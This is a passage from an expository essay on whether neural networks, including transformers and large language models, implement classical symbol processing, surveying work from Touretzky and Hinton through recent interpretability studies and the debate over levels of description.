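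They concluded, I think rightly, that the system refutes any strong claim that distributed networks cannot implement symbol processing. They also anticipated the complaint that they had only found an inefficient way to run a very simple production system. They answered that a network's ability to find the best imperfect match might one day make it more than an implementation, but they had not yet demonstrated this.

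### Why only one rule applies at a time

The network considers many rules and letters in parallel while it searches, but it can apply only one rule with one letter at a time. It represents which letter belongs to which rule only by activating the two together, and this works for just one pair. If it kept two matches active, one rule with x = F and another with x = K, the same units would be active as if the first rule had matched with K and the second with F.

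A separate unit for every combination of rule and letter would remove the ambiguity. But each rule would then become 25 rules without variables, and the system would lose the generality that variables provide. Touretzky and Hinton note that Allen Newell suggested in 1980 that binding variables may be one reason people have to think sequentially. Their network makes this plausible, but it shows only that one way of binding variables without a unit for every combination requires sequential processing.

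Rules are also the only kind of item in the system with its own units. Two rules with similar conditions may have opposite actions, such as adding (H H H) and deleting it. If the two rules shared most of their units, the shared units would have to both excite and inhibit the units for (H H H).

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Since 2021 researchers have built symbol processors out of transformers by writing a program and translating it into weights. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues trace this approach to RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed around the operations of a transformer. For each position in a text, RASP's "select" operation determines which positions to take values from, and "aggregate" combines those values. Together these operations correspond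 to attention. Other operations change the value at a single position, as the feed-forward modules do. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

A small example shows how attention can carry out a program. The input is five words, "dog cat cat fox hen". The first three words set a pattern in which the third repeats the second, and the program has to continue "fox hen" in the same way, so the answer is "hen". If the input were "dog cat dog fox hen", the answer would be "fox".

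Each word has its own activation pattern, in which each variable has its own set of units. Three variables hold the word itself, its group (first or second) and its place within that group (1, 2 or 3). Two more, "role" and "wanted", start empty. An attention module computes a query from one word and compares it with a key from every word up to that point, using dot products. It then copies values from those words, weighting each in proportion to e raised to its score. If the compiler multiplies all scores by 20, a word that originally scored one point more than another gets about 485 million times as much weight, so attention effectively selects the best match.

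| Layer | Word that looks | What it looks for | What it finds | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second "cat" | the same word in place 1 or 2 | first "cat" | role = 2 |
| 2 | "hen" | the word in place 3 | second "cat" | wanted = 2 |
| 3 | "hen" | the wanted place in the second group | "hen" | answer = "hen" |

In the first layer, a word scores 1 if it matches the word being processed, and loses 1 if it is in place 3, so that the second "cat" is not matched to itself. The scores are 0 for "dog", 1 for the first "cat" and 0 for the second. In the third layer, a word gets one point for being in the second group and one for being in the wanted place. "Hen" gets 2 and no other word gets more than 1. The network also does lookups and stores results for the remaining words at every layer, but no later step uses those results.

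The program works for any five words in this arrangement, because "role" records where the repeated word was, not which word it was. Changing "role" at the third word from 2 to 1 makes the network answer "fox". By the standard of causal abstraction, the network implements the program, and nobody had to search for the alignment.

Smolensky and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale. They write programs in a production-system language, PSL, in which each rule tests the values of some variables and sets the values of others. Two compilers in succession turn the program into a transformer. Each rule becomes a layer, whose queries and keys test the condition and whose copied values carry out the action. In one task, the transformer is given an example in which "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", and it must transform "my big dog was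 chased by a small black cat" in the same way. The method works equally well on strings of meaningless symbols, so it can't depend on associations between words. They also prove that PSL can express every computable function.

Their transformer differs from those in ordinary language models. Its attention selects exactly one position, and it has no feed-forward modules, since the task only requires copying symbols. More importantly, they stress that their result is about what transformers can compute, not what transformers can learn. The language models they tested did such tasks with varying success, but this does not show that those models use the compiled algorithm.

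Some work combines designed structure with learning. Smolensky and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Friedman and colleagues trained a restricted transformer whose weights can be translated into a Python program. It learned simple tasks but had difficulty with long inputs and with finding short programs. A restriction that guarantees readable parts may therefore make learning harder.

### A similar program in a trained model

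In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, a language model with about 70 billion weights, a task much like the one with "dog" and "cat". They showed it two complete groups of three random tokens, in which the third token repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB), and then the first two tokens of another group. The model completed this third group correctly 95% of the time. Since the tokens were random, it could not have relied on which words usually occur together.

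They proposed that the model uses three kinds of attention head, which correspond roughly to the three layers of the compiled example. Attention heads are parallel parts of an attention module, each with its own queries, keys and values. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" represent a token by its role, A or B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict the role of the next token. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that has this role in the last group.

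Yang and colleagues identified the first two kinds of head by pairing prompts in which the same token has different roles. In "dog cat dog" the final "dog" is an A, and in "cat dog dog" it is a B. They copied a head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the answer for the other role. Since the token at the end of each group was the same in both prompts, an effect at that position had to come from the token's role. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens.

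A fairly small number of heads had the predicted effects. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the highest scores of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on something like a variable, but the evidence that these heads form a symbol processor is weaker. The outputs of the first two kinds of head still depended partly on which tokens were present, so they did not represent pure roles. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model carries out an approximate version of the algorithm, and suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

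The removal test is also less specific than it seems. Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated strongly (0.82) with scores for heads already known to carry information about which task a set of examples illustrates. Removing heads that help with many such tasks would hurt performance on this one even if they did nothing distinctively symbolic. The swaps are better evidence because they shifted the model toward a particular different answer instead of merely making it fail.

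### When training produces a role variable

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one example per prompt. Most were transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2. For each trained network, they averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between these averages to the activations for a new prompt, at every layer. The "flip rate" is how often this made the network give the answer for the other rule.

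The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 5% with 100 tokens | close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The networks trained on 200 examples had memorised them and failed on new prompts. But those trained with 100 tokens and two rules generalised to new prompts, despite their low flip rate. In another test, Li and Webb let each token appear in only one role during training. The networks still answered almost perfectly on prompts of the same kind, but the flip rate was near zero. Some then failed when the tokens exchanged roles, as one would expect if they had learned which tokens usually go where, but networks with a large vocabulary did not.

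The architecture mattered much less. Three modified transformers had flip rates of about 90% or more, and so did a plain feed-forward network with no attention. This is surprising if one thinks attention is what lets a transformer process symbols.

However, the flip rate does not test for a full symbol processor. With one example per prompt, the answer is always the fourth or fifth token, so a network needs only a switch that selects which one to copy. If the switch does not depend on the particular tokens, changing it will flip every answer. Such a switch has a fairly definite role, but it need not be a symbol that can occur in many different expressions. Li and Webb found the first of Yang's three kinds of head in their transformer, but not the other two. Their network instead appeared to rotate its activation space to bring the right token into the output. How the plain feed-forward network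 works remains an open question.

### From one variable to a whole structure

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for more complex structures. They trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. In three of the four types, an encoder turns the list into a single activation pattern, from which a decoder produces the output. They then tried to replace the whole encoder with one equation:

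h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a letter and rᵢ a vector for its position. The sum of tensor products is Smolensky's method from 1990, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. McCoy and colleagues trained the vectors, W and b to approximate the encoder's patterns, and then gave the approximations to the original decoder. (For ordinary transformers, which produce one pattern per letter, they approximated each pattern separately.)

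When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the decoder produced the entire correct output for over 97% of test lists, on average, in every combination of network and task. It did poorly when every letter had the same role. Having many adjustable numbers does not alone explain this success, because a scheme in which a letter's role depends on its neighbours has 729 roles instead of 21 but did worse.

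McCoy and colleagues report similar structure in seven large language models. In one intervention, they changed the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for a word in a role that the word had not filled when they fitted the equation, which would be unlikely if each pair of word and role had its own unrelated code.

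The experimenter still has to supply the roles. A successful fit shows that the proposed roles are rich enough to describe the patterns, but McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use simpler ones. The equation describes the patterns but doesn't explain how the network produces them. A classical processor needs both structured expressions and rules that operate on them. In the list experiments, the decoder operates on the representations, and the replacement could succeed without anyone knowing how the decoder works. The results are therefore stronger evidence for structured representations than for classical processing.

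### Where the symbols are

The proofs about computing power don't determine what a network's parts represent, because two networks can compute the same function with quite different internal states. When a network is built as a symbol processor, the designer settles this by deciding which states stand for which symbols, but each symbol still doesn't need its own unit. If the activation space of the compiled "dog" and "cat" program were rotated, and the query, key and value weights adjusted to compensate, the network would give the same answers, but its symbols would correspond to directions in that space rather than to single units.

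Touretzky and Hinton's memory is an even clearer case. No single unit stands for the triple (F A B), yet the network can add or delete it with little effect on a few dissimilar triples also in memory.

A trained network isn't given such a design, and correct answers alone don't show that it has learned one. When Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies first reached 95% accuracy, the role intervention almost never changed their answers. After much longer training on the same task, it changed them far more often. These networks could continue the pattern before they had a separate state for the role.

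## At which level of description is a network classical, and at which serial?

When Touretzky and Hinton's network applies a rule, we can describe the event as a change in the list of triples in memory or as the switching of thousands of units. Both descriptions are true, but only the first mentions symbols, so whether a network is classical depends on the level at which we describe it. The choice of level matters if the two descriptions sometimes conflict. Since 1985 researchers have disputed whether they do, and which of them belongs to psychology.

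### Marr's levels and Broadbent's objection

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that we have to understand any information-processing machine at three levels. The computational theory specifies what the machine computes and why that computation is appropriate. The level of representation and algorithm specifies how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes from one to the other. The level of implementation explains how physical parts carry out those steps.

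For addition, the computational theory is that the output is the sum of two numbers. One algorithm adds the digits column by column and carries. Another subtracts 1 from the second number and adds 1 to the first, and repeats this until the second number is 0. Electronic circuits or a person with a pencil could carry out either algorithm. The claim that a system is classical concerns the middle level, that of the algorithm, because it is about symbols and the rules that apply to them.

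The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed a model of memory with distributed representations, and Donald Broadbent objected to it in *A question of levels* (1985). According to their reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he accepted that memory is probably distributed but took this to be a fact about physiology, on which psychological evidence has no bearing. He thought psychology should be concerned with the computational level, and added that a distributed system can't compute anything that a system with localised storage can't.

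Their main reply is that Broadbent left out the middle level, where most psychological theories belong, including their own. Two systems that compute the same function may differ in how long they take and which problems are hard for them. For example, one program can sort 1,000 names by comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons, while a faster method needs about 10,000. Psychologists measure differences of this kind, so their evidence bears on the choice between algorithms.

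John Morton's logogen theory, a rival to the distributed model, gives each word its own detector, called a logogen. Seeing a word makes it easier to recognise again, but the benefit depends on whether the word returns in the same form, so defenders of the theory had to decide whether a word has one logogen or several. In a distributed model, a spoken word and its printed form can produce patterns that overlap to any degree, so Rumelhart and McClelland see no difficulty in the equivalent of "half a logogen". The two theories therefore differ on how the mind represents words as well as on what the mind is made of.

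### The charge of mere implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn called a level of description cognitive if the system's states represent the world at that level. They argued that the systematicity of thought requires structured symbols at the cognitive level. They held that the advantages connectionists claimed for networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, were either available to classical systems too or facts about implementation. To test a claim about networks, they suggested asking whether it is also true of the VAX, an ordinary computer of the time, at its lowest level. There a VAX, like a network, consists of elements that pass on excitation and change state at a threshold, but at the level where it processes representations, it is a von Neumann machine.

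On this view, a network that succeeds as a model of reasoning merely implements a classical mind. Saying "merely" assumes that an explanation can hold regardless of what implements the thing it explains. *Marr's Three Levels* illustrates this with genetics. We can predict how organisms inherit traits without knowing about DNA, because the prediction would hold whatever genes were made of. Similarly, Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that people who build molecular models of rocks do not claim to have a new theory of geology.

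Some connectionists would accept that their networks implement classical systems. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, contrasts the system he built with Hinton, which implements classical symbol processing, with an "eliminative" connectionism that rejects symbol manipulation as a level for describing the mind. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought most connectionists could not call their models implementations. These models assign content to units or groups of units, which makes them theories of cognition by the definition above. They would then be rivals of the classical theory, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they were bad theories.

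The charge assumes that there is an exact classical description for the network to implement. Rumelhart and McClelland had already questioned this with an example from programming. When a compiler translates a program from Pascal, a high-level language, into low-level assembly code, the two versions correspond exactly. But a program written directly in assembly code may have no exact Pascal equivalent, because compilers produce only a small fraction of possible assembly programs. Nobody compiled the brain from a symbolic program, so we can't assume that it has an exact symbolic description.

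A Pascal program can always imitate the assembly code instruction by instruction, but its variables would stand for the machine's registers and addresses, not for prices or names, so it would not be a higher-level description. Similarly, when an ordinary computer simulates a network, the simulation is a classical program whose symbols stand for weights and activations. It does not follow that the network evaluates "Dogs have fur" by applying rules to symbols for dogs and fur.

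### Exact laws below the level of concepts

Smolensky compares networks to quantum mechanics and symbolic models to classical mechanics. Newton's laws are easier to use and nearly correct for most everyday objects, but the exact quantum laws apply to smaller things and explain when Newton's laws fail. Likewise, he thinks the exact laws of cognition concern the activations of units and the weights of their connections, at a level between neurons and concepts. Symbolic rules approximate the resulting behaviour, and a good theory has to explain when the approximation works.

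He compares three machines carrying out the same mental process: a brain, a network that models it, and an ordinary computer running a symbolic model. The symbolic model can be described exactly at the level of concepts, so we can predict its behaviour without considering lower levels. The network can be described exactly only at the level of units and weights. Describing it in terms of concepts gives a good approximation when the process is the conscious use of rules, and a rough one when the process is intuitive. The brain can be described exactly only at the level of neurons, and even a successful network would describe it approximately. He accepts that we can ignore a model's implementation, since it makes no difference how someone builds the units of his network. He denies only that the level of concepts is low enough for exact predictions. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1987),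 in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, found this conjecture about the symbolic level well worth exploring.

Smolensky illustrates the idea with a network that he and Mary Riley designed to answer questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each current, voltage and resistance has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each unit in a second set stands for a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. For instance, Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) allows current, resistance and voltage to all go up. The law itself is spread over the units for all the combinations it allows, and no unit stands for it.

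The network answers a question by changing its units' values hundreds of times to find the state that best fits the question and the allowed combinations. The changes gradually become less random, as in Touretzky and Hinton's network. Groups of these small changes add up to larger decisions, such as the decision that a certain voltage has risen. The larger decisions occur in essentially the same order as the steps of a symbolic program that reasons from the given facts to their consequences.

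If a question has exactly one correct answer and the network has unlimited time, it will provably find that answer, as if it had the laws of circuits written inside it. With less time, it is more likely to give a wrong one. If the question contains contradictory information, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible, which may mean violating Ohm's law. A system of strict logical rules could deduce anything from the contradiction. If the question contains too little information, the network picks one of the answers consistent with it, where strict deduction might yield none.

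The circuit network is a clear case in which rules describe the behaviour well without being stored as rules. Its designers chose its connections by hand for one small circuit, so it illustrates how human intuition might work but is not evidence that intuition does work that way.

### Which errors would count?

If a network exactly implements a symbolic system, the symbolic account should predict everything the network does unless something breaks. If the symbolic account is only an approximation, the network should also show errors and other effects that we can predict only from its units and weights.

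Young children often say "went" correctly and later start saying "goed". The traditional explanation is that they have learned a rule for adding "-ed" and apply it too widely. Smolensky discusses a network model in which the weights produce "went" while the child knows only a few, mostly irregular verbs, but no longer do so once many regular verbs use the same weights. Both accounts predict the mistake, so choosing between them would require further details, such as which verbs children get wrong and when.

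Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argue that damage to a distributed code tends to produce errors of related meaning, because similar items have similar patterns. A damaged network might produce "apricot" instead of "peach". In the standard computer code for text, by contrast, "c" and "b" differ in one binary digit, so a fault could turn "cat" into "bat", which is related only in spelling. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already replied to such arguments that a classical memory can spread its symbols out too. Chater and Oaksford answer that spreading out an arbitrary code works like keeping several copies and does not produce errors of related meaning.

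That is right about arbitrary codes, but a programmer could give similar codes to words with similar meanings. A fault would then turn "peach" into "apricot" even in a machine that follows its rules exactly. Such errors therefore show that a symbol's code has meaningful internal structure, but not that rules only approximate what the system does with the symbol.

Deviations in an undamaged system are better evidence. Even Touretzky and Hinton's network, built to implement a symbol processor, makes errors when it stores several triples that differ only in their last letter. In the symbolic account, the memory is a list, so the similarity of the items should not matter. To predict the errors, we need to know which letters each unit responds to. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in a language model may be another example, because their outputs depended partly on the particular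 tokens, whereas under the proposed algorithm they should have depended only on the tokens' roles.

Ordinary computers also depart from their programs' descriptions, for example when a sum is too large for its memory cell. Engineers keep such cases rare and can usually predict where they will occur. Some deviations therefore don't refute the claim that a network implements a symbol processor. Deviations throughout normal use, which Smolensky expects for intuitive thinking, would count against the claim more than deviations only at the edges of the network's working range.

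Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept even frequent deviations, since they say that behaviour always results from an interaction between symbols and the medium that carries them. A classical system might apply a rule to some degree when the rule's conditions are nearly met, and the details could depend on the implementation. Chater and Oaksford regard this as a concession, because knowing the rules would no longer be enough to predict what the system will do. I think they are right that it gives up the claim that psychologists can ignore the lower level, but Fodor and Pylyshyn can still claim that there are symbols and rules.

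### Serial at one level and parallel at another

A system can also be serial at one level and parallel at another. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that most programs on a VAX are serial, although electrical activity runs through almost the whole device at once. The same VAX can simulate a parallel machine, in which case the relevant algorithm is parallel.

| System | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
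| Network simulated on an ordinary computer | instructions run in series | units of a layer work in parallel |
| Network that settles into one state after another | units work in parallel | settled states follow in series |
| Language model | units of a layer work in parallel | tokens follow in series |

The serial order in the simulated network belongs only to the simulation. A computer running the simulation computes the activations of the four hidden units in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A one at a time. None of these activations depends on the others, so the computer could calculate them in any order and get the same result.

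In a language model, the order of the tokens matters because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Even the computation of a single token is parallel only within each layer, since each layer needs the previous layer's output. So "serial" applies only relative to a level of description, but whether the steps at that level depend on one another is a matter of fact.

The second row of the table fits a proposal by Smolensky about how a network could follow rules that it has memorised in words, such as "if the light is red, stop". The network would store each rule as a pattern. When the rule's condition is present, the connections restore the rest of the pattern, just as they complete any other partial pattern. The network then carries out the rule's action. Each retrieval is parallel, but the network can retrieve and interpret only one rule at a time, so it applies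 the rules in series. In 1988 nobody could build such a network, because it would have to understand language.

If the proposal is correct, people reason step by step because they can follow only one verbal instruction at a time, not because the brain has a serial processor. With practice, the weights come to produce the action directly from the situation, before the network can retrieve a rule. A task that was serial at the level of concepts then becomes parallel at that level too. Smolensky adds that a pianist who has learned to read several notes at once might be able to apply several musical rules together.

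A system can be serial without being classical. A language model produces text as a series of separate symbols, but this does not establish whether it chooses each one by applying rules to symbols.

### Can both descriptions be right?

Several philosophers and psychologists have tried to accommodate both kinds of model. They disagree on whether a higher-level item with content, such as a symbol or a belief, needs a separate part of the network.

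Clark rejects the assumption that one architecture must explain all of thought, so for him, whether the classical account is accurate depends on the task. A brain that works like a network might simulate a classical machine when someone deliberately works through a logical argument, but not when the same person recognises a friend. The classical account could be accurate for the logical argument, and its symbols would then have to correspond to states that the brain can set and use separately. For recognising a friend, a symbolic description might be a useful summary without corresponding to any such states.

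Bechtel suggests that many of the symbols are outside the network. Someone who multiplies 47 by 6 on paper first recalls that 6 times 7 is 42, writes down the 2 and carries the 4. She then works out that 6 times 4 is 24, adds the 4, and writes 28 in front of the 2. Each step calls for a quick response to a familiar pattern, and the paper keeps the results. The person and the paper together manipulate symbols in series, although she need not have a separate inner state for each numeral on the page. But she has to respond differently to different numerals, so this account reduces the need for inner symbols but still requires inner states that distinguish one symbol from another. Language models use their own text much as she uses the paper.

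Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, defines a level of description by the objects and properties it mentions. We can then relate two levels by finding correlations between their properties, such as between being a liquid and certain properties of molecules. These correlations may be exact or approximate, and they do not require a separate part for each higher-level property (no single molecule is liquid). Corbi also disputes Ramsey and colleagues' claim about propositional modularity, because he thinks everyday psychology treats beliefs as discrete only to a degree.

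Corbi concludes that classical and connectionist models are not necessarily incompatible, but that the success of networks would weaken the case for classical ones. The main argument for a language of thought, a system of inner sentences, is that nothing else explains the structure of thought as well. An alternative would undermine that argument to the extent that it explained this structure, even if it did not prove the classical theory false. Corbi claims only that two well-known objections do not rule out such an explanation.

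Chater and Oaksford agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that the cognitive level is independent of implementation. They distinguish two senses of "independent". In the first, a program can be written down without mentioning the machine that will run it, as programmers do every day. In the second, the machine makes no difference to how the program performs, which nobody believes. Psychologists have to explain performance, so they have to take the machine into account.

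Their example is the algorithm that adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from one and adding 1 to the other. Most people can add a million and a million in less than a second, but this method would take a million steps. Neurons are so slow that some researchers estimated the brain could perform only about 100 steps in series in that time. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that we don't know which events in the brain count as steps. Chater and Oaksford answer that the limit would still exclude many algorithms even if it were ten or a hundred times higher. They are clearly right about this algorithm, since 10,000 steps would be far too few.

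They do not require separate parts for separate contents, because a network that represented chimpanzees and gorillas in separate parts would not automatically apply what it learns about one to the other.

### A variable that moves

Programs provide a simple test of whether a higher-level item needs a separate part at a lower level. Suppose a program stores a variable x, with the value 5, at address 300. While the program runs, the computer may move x to address 812 to free space, record the new address in a table, and use address 300 for something else. No fixed part of the memory is x, but x has a definite value throughout because every instruction that uses it looks up its address in the table.

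Requiring a symbol to have a fixed place is therefore too strong, and Fodor and Pylyshyn don't require it. They note that a VAX may store neighbouring symbols far apart, as long as it treats them as neighbours. But each symbol still has its own place at any given moment, so the example doesn't support the view that contents can share all their parts.

Suppose instead that the program stores x = 5 and y = 3 only as their sum, s = 8, and their difference, d = 2. Each stored number now depends on both x and y. The program can still recover x as half of s + d, and it can raise x to 6 without changing y by adding 1 to both stored numbers, which become 9 and 3. So x never needs its own memory location, as long as the program can read and change it without changing y. If the program kept only the sum, it could no longer distinguish 5 and 3 from 6 and 2, and nothing in its memory would represent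 x = 5.

By this test, Corbi, like Chater and Oaksford, is right not to require separate places. Clark's symbols for deliberate reasoning pass if the brain can set and use them one at a time, even if they share all their neurons. But the test also limits sharing, because if the system cannot distinguish a content from others at the lower level, that content is not available to it at the higher level either.

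The same program can show how an approximation differs from an exact implementation. Suppose a slight fault makes the machine add 1 to s but only 0.9 to d whenever the program raises x by 1. After one such step, x is 5.95 and y is 3.05, so the description "x went up by 1 and y stayed the same" is nearly right. After twenty steps, x should be 25 and y should still be 3, but they are 24 and 4. Someone who knows only the rules for x and y cannot predict this drift, which follows exactly from how the machine changes s and d.
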